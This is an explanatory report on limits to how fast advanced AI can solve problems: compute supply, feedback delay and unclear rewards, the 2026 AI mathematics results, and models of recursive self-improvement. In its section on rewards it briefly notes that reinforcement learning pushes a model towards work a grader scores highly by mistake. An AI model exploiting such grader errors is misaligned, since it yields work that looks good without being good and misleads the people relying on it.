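# Limits on how fast advanced AI can solve problems: compute, feedback delay and unclear rewards

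## The steps of solving a problem and what can slow each

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems already read, write and calculate far faster than people do, but solving a problem usually takes more than thought. An AI with a good idea for a compound still has to wait, as a chemist does, while the compound is made and tested.

Compute, feedback delay and unclear rewards could each limit how fast an advanced AI solves problems. Compute is computing power, counted in arithmetic operations, and AI companies need it to train their systems, run them and test ideas. Feedback delay is the time between taking an action and finding out how well it worked. Rewards are the scores a learning system is given for the quality of its output, and for many kinds of work nobody knows how to compute a good score. Some researchers expect these limits to hold even a very capable AI to a modest pace, while others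 expect such an AI to get past them quickly.

### Where the question came from

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design an even better one. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". His argument doesn't specify how fast this would happen, and it would be slow if each new design took a year to build and test.

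The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had a long dispute, centred on how fast AI would improve, that began on a blog in 2008 and was published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky thought that a single AI might improve itself so fast that it left the rest of the world behind in weeks or even hours. Hanson expected progress to come from many small innovations spread over many organisations, with no single system getting far ahead of the others. Yudkowsky later framed the question in terms of returns, meaning how much further improvement an AI gets from using its intelligence to improve itself.

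In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, extended the question from AI research to everything else. Economists ask how much one more worker or machine adds when other things are in short supply. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. Amodei proposed asking, in the same way, how much greater intelligence helps with a given task, and how soon. His list of possible limits included the speed of the outside world, data, human institutions and the laws of physics. He added that some systems are chaotic, so even an enormous increase in computing power lets anyone predict them only slightly further ahead.

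Amodei found it equally implausible that superior intelligence would transform the world in days and that it would add very little. He expected other factors to heavily limit what intelligence could achieve at first, but thought it would get around many of them over time. He then guessed at speeds for particular fields.

### How AI systems learn and work

Most of the systems in this debate are language models. A language model is a very large set of numbers and a program that uses them to continue a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training sets the numbers, beginning with pretraining, in which the model predicts the next token across a vast collection of writing and code, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the numbers to make the right tokens more likely.

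Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model attempts tasks, a grader gives each attempt a reward, and the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader can be a program, a person or another AI model.

Running a model means using it with its numbers fixed. This also takes compute, because current models write out long reasoning before they answer. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Noam Brown*, 2026) that models do better on basically any reasoning test the longer they think. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code, and uses the outcome of each step to choose the next. A company with enough compute can run thousands of agents at once.

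### A loop of four steps

Solving a hard problem usually means repeating four steps: proposing an answer, testing it, scoring the result, and learning from the score to make the next proposal a little better.

To fix a software bug, an agent proposes a change to the code, runs the tests, counts how many pass, and uses the failures to write another change. This cycle may take a minute. An agent might propose a drug to prevent heart attacks just as quickly, but testing it takes years because researchers have to wait to see how many people in the trial have heart attacks. After a class has taken a new school history course, competent teachers may still disagree about whether it was any good.

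Limited compute can slow the proposing step, since every token of reasoning requires arithmetic. It can also slow testing when the test is itself a computation. For example, an AI company has to train a model with a new training method to find out whether the method works.

Feedback delay slows testing. Amodei notes that in biology, growing cells or waiting for a reaction can take days or weeks, animal experiments take months, and human studies often take years. This delays learning from the results, whether the AI keeps notes on the project or its makers retrain it.

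Unclear rewards affect scoring and, through it, learning. A proof check or a software test supplies a verifiable reward, which a program can compute correctly with little compute. The history course is a judgement-heavy task, where no such test can settle the quality of the work. Reinforcement learning pushes a model towards whatever the grader scores highly, including work it scores highly by mistake, so inaccurate scores can teach the model the wrong thing as well as slow its learning.

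There is also a tradeoff between fast feedback and clear rewards. A drug company that cannot wait to count heart attacks may measure cholesterol instead, which responds within weeks. Cholesterol is then a proxy, a quantity measured in place of the one that matters because it is quicker or cheaper to observe. This shortens the test but makes the result a less reliable guide to whether the drug prevents heart attacks.

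### What faster thinking buys

In 1967 the computer scientist Gene Amdahl made an argument about computers with many processors that carries over to this loop. Speeding up one part of a job helps only in proportion to the time that part used to take. If a share *p* of the time goes to a part that becomes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes *S* times faster, where

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Suppose one turn of the loop takes ten days, with six spent thinking and four spent testing, waiting and scoring. Then *p* is 0.6. An AI that thinks 100 times faster cuts the six days to about an hour and a half, but the other four days don't change. The turn now takes 4.06 days, so *S* is 2.46. Thinking 1,000 times faster would raise *S* only to about 2.50, and no speed of thought could raise it above 2.5. If the AI thinks 100 times faster and the four days are also halved, the turn takes 2.06 days,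 which is nearly five times faster than at the start.

Most claims that the outside world will hold AI back rely on this arithmetic. It is correct for a fixed procedure, but a better thinker may not need to follow the same procedure.

The number of turns is the main thing the formula leaves out. Suppose a human team would need twenty turns of ten days each, or 200 days. An AI that thinks faster but chooses experiments no better also needs twenty turns, and finishes in 81 days. If it chooses experiments well enough to need only five turns, it finishes in about 20 days, a tenth of the human team's time, even though each test takes just as long. At 100 times human speed, it can do 400 days' worth of thinking about what to try next during each four-day wait. When tests don't depend on one another, it can also run several during the same four days.

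How far thinking can replace testing depends on the problem. Amodei expects AI to design better experiments and to learn more from the first round, so that the second can focus on the key questions. But many experiments must be done in sequence, each building on the last, and he says this may set a minimum time for a project such as a cancer cure. He gives particle physics as an example of a field short of data. Physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and he doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. Amdahl's law is therefore a good guide to how long a given plan will take, but it limits how fast the problem can be solved only if nobody finds a better plan.

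### Mathematics, where almost nothing has to wait

In mathematics, the loop of proposing, testing and scoring can run with almost no input from the outside world. A proposed proof is text, and if someone writes it in Lean, a programming language in which a program checks every step, the test is a computation and the score is yes or no. If the three limits explain much of what slows AI elsewhere, AI should have advanced fastest in mathematics, and its progress there in 2026 was very fast.

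The best-documented case is the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million dollars each since 2000. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without bound in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how a system of AI agents proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The group that found the answer had about 10,000 agents working at once and reached it 88 hours after the first agents started. An AI model then took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it.

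The run included all four steps of the loop. OpenAI's staff had some groups of agents try to prove that flows stay smooth and others try to disprove it. Meanwhile, nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours solving an easier related problem about the Euler equations, which leave out the fluid's viscosity. The staff gave this solution to the Navier–Stokes agents as a starting point. They also used an AI tool to collect each group's most useful ideas and passed these to the other groups. When a further-trained version of the model became available partway through, they switched to it. The run fitted many rounds of proposing, checking and learning into less than four days because each round had to wait only for computers.

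The 88 hours don't include the days OpenAI spent training the model before the first agents started. That training began on 28 August. The figure also doesn't account for a useful hint that a solution was within reach, as OpenAI began the effort after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of the prize problems.

On 6 October OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had posed about 4,000 problems to its model, and that a result took on average some three hours of ordinary compute, worth very roughly $100 to $1,000. More than nine in ten problems therefore produced nothing for the release. This failure rate hardly matters when a failed attempt costs a few hundred dollars and involves no waiting. It would matter much more in clinical trials, which cost far more and take far longer.

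On 20 November Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are spaced and was arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in the six months to early December. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four.

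Even here, scoring is not fully automatic. Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement as written, but a person still has to check that the statement is the one mathematicians had in mind. That can be quick, as with one of the largest October results, a partial step towards the Riemann hypothesis, whose statement in Lean is nine lines long. But Leech and colleagues report that only 42% of the October results came with a complete Lean proof, and the rest depend on slower checks. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen.

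Nobody has a checker for one part of mathematics. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that AI is starting to automate proof but has shown very little sign of asking powerful questions or opening up new fields. Patel (2026) grants this in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, but replies that AI solved a prize problem without those abilities. Patel also grants that AI has done disproportionately well at finding counterexamples, single cases that refute a general claim, but the counts don't support this. Counterexamples make up 21% of the October results, and djbinder found that among the 300 most-discussed problems they account for a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human ones over the past decade. Ord's objection still holds, because a proof of a general theorem also answers a question that someone else asked.

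A theorem can also be proved long before anyone finds a use for it. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical implications of the October results, though he had no doubt that some of the ideas would prove useful once people understood them. Anyone who builds something on those ideas will still have to test it as usual and wait for the results.

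Mathematics still needed compute. The Navier–Stokes agents produced about 130 billion tokens, which Patel equates to 4,000 years of one person thinking full time. To fit that into 88 hours, OpenAI ran the agents in parallel, which Brown says is less efficient than one long line of reasoning because no single agent has everything in view. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported that OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the roughly 300 billion tokens for all the problems OpenAI attempted in that effort would have cost $15 million at the public prices of its GPT-6 Astra model, of which the Navier–Stokes share is about $6.5 million. OpenAI also could not pursue every problem at full strength, and it took agents off the other prize problems to put enough on Navier–Stokes.

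## How much computing power there can be and how fast it can grow

No company can increase its supply of chips much within a week, however capable its AI. Over several years the supply can grow a great deal, and by late 2026 the world's stock was more than doubling every year.

### The world's stock of AI chips

Analysts count AI compute in H100-equivalents. The H100, a chip Nvidia began selling in 2022, performs roughly a thousand trillion arithmetic operations a second, and a newer chip that does three times as much counts as three H100s. Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes the most complete public counts. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Epoch AI put the 60 or so largest data centres, some still under construction, at about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. That implies a worldwide total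 of about 44 million.

In January the count was just over 15 million H100 equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The stock probably didn't triple in six months, though, because the January figure was a minimum and drew on companies' financial reports, which come out well after the sales they cover. The January stock needed over 10 gigawatts of power. By July AI was drawing tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

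Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled during 2025. Growth in new sales is a better guide to the future. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. There are hints of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI notes that they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the stock will eventually slow to the same rate, at which a thousandfold increase takes about seven and a half years.

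This is faster than some well-known forecasters expected. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025, projected that the stock of computing power would grow 2.25-fold a year, with better chips contributing a factor of 1.35 and more chips a factor of 1.65.

One company can increase its computing power faster than the world does by outbidding others. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million two years later. Dylan Patel, who founded the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, said in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (2026) that the two companies already take about a third of the compute coming online. Their combined share can therefore at most triple, and after that they can add compute only as fast as the world does.

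Money and electricity could both slow the growth. Dylan Patel puts AI capital spending at a little over $1 trillion in 2026 and more than $2 trillion in 2028. If yearly additions of compute are to keep growing 2.5-fold each year, they must rise about sixfold over those two years, so if spending only doubles, each dollar must buy three times as much compute. The five largest American builders were also on course, by the third quarter of 2026, to spend more on construction and equipment than their operations bring in, so they would have to borrow. But customers want far more compute than they can get. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply, and Patel says that Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million per megawatt of compute that costs $10 million to $15 million. While margins stay that high, investors have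 good reason to keep lending.

Supplying enough electricity looks harder. OpenAI's power capacity rose from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts over the two years in which its compute rose about sixteenfold. Most of the growth therefore came from using more power, while compute per watt improved only about 1.3-fold a year. If compute per watt improves at the same rate worldwide, power use must grow 1.9-fold a year for compute to grow 2.5-fold. At that rate, AI's power use would rise from 20 gigawatts to about 3,500 gigawatts, the average the whole world now generates, in around eight years. Either compute per watt will improve faster, power generation will grow enormously, or growth in compute will slow.

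### What takes months and what takes years

Companies can build data centres quickly. According to Epoch AI, xAI's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis grew from the computing power of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips in September 2024 to that of 200,000 in February 2025. Since Colossus 1 opened, the size of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months.

Data centres need chips, and the factories that make them take years to build. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, broke ground on its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and reached volume production there in late 2024. Such a factory needs extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on a chip. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes these machines, and each contains about 100,000 parts from hundreds of suppliers. Chipmakers usually order them a year or more ahead. If every chipmaker wanted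 twice as many, ASML's suppliers would first have to expand their own production.

A more intelligent AI could shorten some of this delay, because part of it is time spent thinking. It could find sites with spare power, plan building work so that crews wait less, and track down the causes of faulty chips in existing factories, which would raise output without any new building. It could also design better chips for existing production lines. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very capable AI, suggests in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that anyone in a hurry would exhaust such quick gains first. The essay estimates that training a new leading model takes about three months, getting new chip technology into factories and printing a stock of chips takes many months, and building factories takes years.

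Other delays are physical or legal. A silicon wafer spends around three months going through hundreds of steps in the factory, and the chemistry determines how long many of those steps take. Planning authorities also set their own timetables. An AI might invent a process with fewer steps, but its owners would still face the same delays while building and testing it.

Forethought still expects these loops to speed up eventually. Historically, each doubling of the resources devoted to hardware research has brought about five doublings in compute per dollar, so AI that did the chip companies' research could have large effects. Forethought gives a 65% chance that such a loop would accelerate on its own. It gives 80% for a separate loop in which robots build and run the chip factories, since twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, and about 90% for both loops combined with better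 software. These are rough guesses that leave out regulation and conflict. Even in the favourable case, the waiting times might hold progress to about the pace of 2020–2024 at first, and it would become very fast only later.

The waiting time also affects the shape of the growth. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that if each round of improvement takes a fixed time, progress cannot become infinite by any finite date, however large the improvements become. Mathematically, that can happen only if the rounds keep getting shorter. Growth with fixed rounds could still be extremely fast. If each new generation of factories took two years and multiplied output by ten, compute would rise 100,000-fold in a decade.

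### The least energy a computation can use

Physics puts a floor under the energy cost of ordinary computing. When a circuit adds two numbers and keeps only the sum, it loses information, because many pairs of numbers have the same sum. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit must release heat of at least

E = kT ln 2

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and *T* is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this comes to roughly 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

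To compare this with real chips, *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates how many bits an operation erases. An operation on 8-bit numbers turns two numbers into one, so it erases at least eight bits, and the paper allows ten to cover the intermediate steps. That gives a minimum of about 3 × 10⁻²⁰ joules per operation. Current chips use about 10⁻¹³ joules, roughly three million times as much.

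Real machines will probably always use well above Landauer's minimum energy per operation. One reason is thermal noise. A circuit holds a bit in one of two states separated by an energy barrier, and the random motion of heat sometimes pushes it over. The chance of this falls off as e^(−E/kT), where *E* is the height of the barrier. A chip with a hundred billion transistors, each switching a billion times a second, has 10²⁰ chances for an error every second. To limit errors to one a second, the barrier must be about 46*kT*, and a circuit that loses that energy as heat at every switch uses 66 times Landauer's minimum. Switching quickly wastes more energy. Chips also spend much of their energy moving numbers between memory and the arithmetic units, which requires charging wires far larger than a transistor.

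Davidson and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that present chip technology can become only about 200 times more efficient. Going further would take a different kind of device. One candidate is a reversible computer, which keeps enough information at each step to undo that step. It erases almost nothing, so Landauer's limit doesn't apply to it. But it saves energy only when its circuits run slowly, so it would need many more of them to do the same work in the same time.

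Energy supply also has a very distant limit. Davidson and colleagues estimated in early 2025 that AI used 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity and could perhaps use a hundred times more. Part of that increase has already happened, since 20 gigawatts is about 0.6%. They also estimated that solar power on Earth could supply 3,000 times the energy the economy now captures, and that collectors in space could multiply this by another billion. The 200-fold gain left in current technology, and the years it takes to build factories and power stations, will constrain growth long before these limits do.

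### How fast one chain of reasoning can run

A company that doubles its chips can run twice as many agents, but each agent thinks no faster. A language model writes its tokens in order, and to produce each one the chips must read the parts of the model in use out of memory. For a single chain of reasoning, this sets a limit:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / bytes read per token

Suppose a model reads 100 gigabytes for every token, and its chip can read 8 terabytes a second, about the speed of a good AI chip in 2025. The model can then generate a single chain of tokens at no more than 80 tokens a second. The chip can serve many users during the same read, so total output can be very high while each user still waits.

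Engineers can divide the model among many chips so that each reads only a small part, but the chips must then exchange results at every layer. If there are 100 layers and each exchange takes ten microseconds, the exchanges alone take a millisecond per token. This limits a single chain of tokens to 1,000 tokens a second, however many chips are used. Some of this delay is signal travel time, since even light covers only 30 centimetres in a nanosecond. Most of it comes from the electronics at each end, which designers can improve.

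Designers can raise the limit in several ways. A small, fast model can guess the next several tokens and let the large model check them all in one pass, which saves time whenever the guesses are right. Designers can also put more of the model in memory on the chip itself, where reading is much faster. Hardware has been improving in these respects. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. The 4.6-fold figure measures total output, so it doesn't show how much faster any one agent became.

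OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents each wrote about 40 tokens a second on average. At that speed, a single agent would have needed about a century to write as much as all of them did together. OpenAI could finish in four days only because the work split into thousands of lines of work that could run in parallel.

Some problems can't be divided among computers working in parallel. In 1999 the cryptographer Ron Rivest published a puzzle that required squaring a number about 80 trillion times, with each squaring starting from the result of the last, so a million computers would be no faster than one. Rivest expected it to take about 35 years, allowing for progress in hardware. Bernard Fabrot, a Belgian programmer, solved it in 2019 after running an ordinary desktop computer for three and a half years. A second team, using specially configured chips and a better squaring method, needed about two months.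 Both still had to do every squaring in order, but they did each one much faster than Rivest had assumed. It is unclear how much of science and engineering resembles this puzzle. Most projects contain some steps that must be done in order, but few consist only of such steps.

### Problems whose cost grows exponentially

For some problems, even a huge increase in compute helps little. Suppose a planner has to set *n* switches, each on or off, and can find the best combination only by trying them all. There are 2ⁿ combinations, so each extra switch doubles the work. A thousand is about 2¹⁰, so a thousand times as much compute lets the planner handle about ten more switches, and a trillion times as much allows about forty more.

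Even if a computer spent only the minimum energy that Landauer's limit allows for one bit on each combination, trying every combination of 200 on-off switches would use all the sun's output for nearly 400,000 years. Greater intelligence can't change that total, but it might remove the need to try every combination.

In practice, people every day solve large problems for which there is no known method that is fast in every case. A standard example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of points. In 2006 a team of mathematicians found the shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that it was the shortest. The number of possible routes has more than 380,000 digits, but the team succeeded because they could rule out vast families of routes at once. A delivery company doesn't need the shortest route, and simple methods take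 only seconds to find one that is a few per cent longer.

Sometimes reformulating a problem makes it easier to solve. A protein is a chain that folds into a particular shape, and it has far too many possible shapes to search. AlphaFold, which Google DeepMind unveiled in 2020, predicts most proteins' shapes well without this search because it learned patterns from known proteins. But this approach relied on some 170,000 structures that biologists had spent decades measuring.

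These workarounds aren't always available. A guess that gets nearly all of an encryption key right doesn't decrypt the message, and cipher designers choose problems in which a near miss gives no clue to the answer. In most practical work, though, a good answer is almost as useful as the best one, so exponential growth in the computation needed to find the best answer is a weaker argument against fast progress than it first appears. It does mean that no AI, however advanced, could compute the answer to every problem.

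### How much more the same hardware could do

Better software lets the same chips achieve more. Researchers measure this as effective compute, the compute an older method would need to get the same result. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that better training methods have recently raised effective compute about threefold a year, with perhaps another threefold from improvements made after pretraining. In what they call a rough research note, Davidson and colleagues estimate that software could eventually raise effective compute about ten trillion times (13 orders of magnitude).

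Their argument starts from the human brain. They assume that a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ operations and that training a future GPT-6 would take 10²⁹. If an operation in a chip is about as useful as one in a brain, matching the brain's efficiency would save five orders of magnitude. They then add another 4 to 12 because the brain is far from ideal. People spend little of their lives in focused study, much of what they see and hear teaches them little, and evolution had to build the brain out of living cells by blind trial and error. The total is 9 to 17 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 13.

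The first step now looks too generous. In December 2026 Our World in Data put the estimated training compute of GPT-6 Astra at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, the highest figure for any model in Epoch AI's database. That is roughly 1,000 times the compute of a human lifetime's learning, whereas Davidson and colleagues assumed 100,000 times. Their method would now give 7 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 11. The brain figure is also very uncertain, since serious estimates of the brain's operations per second span at least four orders of magnitude.

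It is even harder to estimate how far software could go beyond the brain. One approach uses a 2022 result from DeepMind, whose researchers trained more than 400 language models to find the best way to use a fixed amount of compute. They found that a model's size and the amount of data it learns from should grow in proportion. Their model Chinchilla beat a model four times its size that was trained with the same compute on much less data. By this rule, the brain is far too big for the small amount of experience it gets, and a smaller brain that learned for longer would make better use of the same computation.

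Taken to its limit, the rule oddly implies that the ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and would learn for a million years, according to Forethought's podcast *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026). In it, James Tillman, a researcher at Forethought, doubts the estimate based on this reasoning, and there is good reason to. The DeepMind team fitted its rule to language models learning from text, and nobody has tested it on anything like a brain. A network with a honeybee's billion or so connections may be too small to hold what an educated adult knows, however long it trains. It would also need a million years' worth of varied and useful experience. If the rule fails well before networks get that small, software may still be able to improve far beyond the brain, but by much less than this calculation implies.

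Large gains in effective compute also sound more dramatic than they are. Forethought's 2025 essay uses a slightly lower figure for software, 12 orders of magnitude, and equates it to about four jumps in ability the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, if past relationships hold. At threefold growth a year, 12 orders of magnitude would take 25 years. Four such jumps within a year or two would still be momentous, so much depends on whether AI can find the improvements faster than people have.

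Past progress may also overstate the gains possible on fixed hardware. Some improvements make a large difference only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example of a method that improves efficiency by only 10% in a small run but fourfold in one 100,000 times larger. Epoch AI suggests that most software progress may be due to better data, and that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a handful of methods that became more valuable as training runs grew. If those methods did matter that much, a company whose stock of chips stopped growing would find fewer gains than the trend implies. Davidson accepts the point but expects the effect to be small, guessing that AI companies measure their progress every few months and that their training runs don't grow enough in that time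 to distort the result much. The companies haven't published the measurements that would settle how large the effect is.

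## Whether a fixed supply of compute would stop AI from speeding up AI research

AI researchers find software improvements mostly by experiment, because no theory reliably predicts how a large model will respond to a new training method. They train one model with the change and one without, and compare them. They start with small models, drop most of the ideas, and repeat the promising tests at larger sizes, because a method that helps a small model may do nothing for a big one. All of this takes compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took 90% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, and final training runs took only 10%.

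*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that if AI could do everything these researchers do, OpenAI's chips could do the daily work of about 20 million of them. The chips can produce about 10¹³ tokens a day, and models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours. The estimate could be ten times too high or too low, and it assumes that an expert-level AI would need no more compute to run than today's models. But the leading companies employ only thousands of researchers, so even two million would be roughly a thousandfold increase.

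AI researchers would have to share a fixed supply of compute for their experiments. If experiments limit progress, most of the extra researchers would be waiting for a turn. But if good thinking can make up for scarce experiments, progress might accelerate with little or no new hardware, because AI would be improving its own software, and better software lets the same chips run more and better AI researchers. This is called a software intelligence explosion. The argument over whether it could happen relies on two formulas, one for how quickly ideas get harder to find and one for how well research labour can replace compute.

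### Returns to research

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. The two researchers need three months to write the six papers, and then four researchers need four and a half months to write the 18. Progress continues, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

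Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers, and each later doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the one before. Two researchers finish the second doubling in a month and a half, and every later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the previous one. Mathematically, efficiency becomes infinite after eight months, but in reality it would reach physical limits first.

Which of these cases applies depends on the returns to research, *r*, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If AI does all the research on fixed hardware, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. Progress therefore accelerates without new hardware if *r* is above 1. At *r* = 3, for example, each doubling takes 37% less time than the last. The pace is steady at *r* = 1, and at *r* = 0.7 each doubling takes 35% longer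 than the last. Progress can still be fast at first when *r* is below 1. If the first doubling took a month and *r* were 0.7, software would become about 30 times more efficient in the first year.

Economists usually write the process behind this as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

where *A* is software efficiency and *E* is research effort. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much the pace gains from extra effort at any one time. The returns to research are λ/β. When AI does the research, *E* grows in proportion to *A*, so the growth rate of *A* is proportional to A^(λ−β), which rises over time if λ is greater than β.

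Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated *r* for Epoch AI by comparing the pace of software progress with the growth in published research. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9 across computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The uncertainty is large, and the 90% range lies wholly above 1 only for language models, where it is 1.07 to 3.2. Publications are a rough measure of research input. For example, language models borrowed important ideas from computer vision, and a count of language papers leaves out that work.

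Chan and colleagues calculate from the averages of these estimates that if AI did all the research and nothing else limited progress, it would be ten times faster after about 17 months. But the calculation uses a λ of 1.4, which means that doubling the number of researchers overnight would make progress 2.6 times faster. This is hard to believe, since researchers duplicate one another's work. Halving both λ and β leaves *r* unchanged but increases the time from 17 months to about 32.

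A more basic problem is that all these estimates come from years when compute was growing very fast, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from having more chips.

### The ceiling that scarce compute would set

The second formula, the constant-elasticity production function, treats compute as an input in its own right:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here *K* is research compute, *L* is research labour, *Y* is the pace of software progress and α is the weight on compute. The parameter ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually report it as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). When σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for a shortage of compute. When σ is below 1, research needs both inputs, and a shortage of one limits what the other can add.

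If *K*, *L* and *Y* all equal 1 today and the two inputs have equal weight, the limit is the value *Y* approaches as labour grows without bound. When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, so *Y* approaches 0.5^(1/ρ), which equals 2^(−1/ρ). More AI researchers, or cleverer ones, could not push progress past this ceiling, which is 32 times today's pace (2⁵) at ρ = −0.2 and about 5.7 times (2^2.5) at ρ = −0.4.

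| ρ | σ | Pace with 10 times the labour | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Pace with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no ceiling |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |

Once the pace of research neared its limit, it would start to fall, because ideas would keep getting harder to find and adding researchers could no longer make up for that.

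Researchers at Epoch AI raised this objection using a σ of 0.7, from a study of American manufacturing. Other economic estimates of ρ range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which implies a ceiling between roughly 2 and 100 times today's pace. None of these values comes from AI research.

### What AI companies' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to fill this gap. They assembled 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, covering staff numbers, wages, compute and the price of renting chips. They assumed that each company chose the cheapest mix of people and compute for the research it wanted done. In that case

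ln(K/L) = σ · ln(w/p) + constant

where *w* is the wage and *p* the price of compute. If chips get 1% cheaper relative to staff, the company uses about σ% more compute per researcher.

Whitfill and Wu first used total research compute as *K* and estimated σ at 2.58, so labour could easily replace compute. They then used the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest model instead, and estimated σ at −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

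The two results conflict because the price of compute fell while the price of a large experiment rose. Chips became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute. Buyers do this when one input can easily replace another. But the largest models grew so fast that running an experiment nearly as large became more expensive every year, even with cheaper chips. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on these experiments, as buyers do with something they can't do without.

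Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for most companies' research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. As for the first estimate, if total compute were the right measure, adding the size of the training run to the analysis should not have changed σ, but σ fell from 2.58 to about zero.

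In Whitfill and Wu's model, if σ is above 1, the condition for acceleration is still *r* > 1. If σ is below 1, fixed compute caps research effort, and progress can accelerate only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find it implausible that ideas would get easier to find, because a fixed number of human researchers could then make progress accelerate without AI.

Ho and Whitfill also worked out the intermediate case, where σ equals 1. There is no ceiling in this case, but holding compute fixed still weakens the feedback because only labour grows. The returns to research, *r*, must be multiplied by labour's share of research spending. OpenAI's 2024 budget included about $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries. After some adjustments, Ho and Whitfill put labour's share at about a third, which lowers their central estimates of *r* from 1.2–1.9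 to 0.4–0.6, well below the threshold. Forethought had guessed that *r* lies between 1 and 4, allowing for improvements that the published estimates leave out, such as better ways of using a trained model. A third of that is 0.3 to 1.3, so acceleration remains possible under this more generous estimate.

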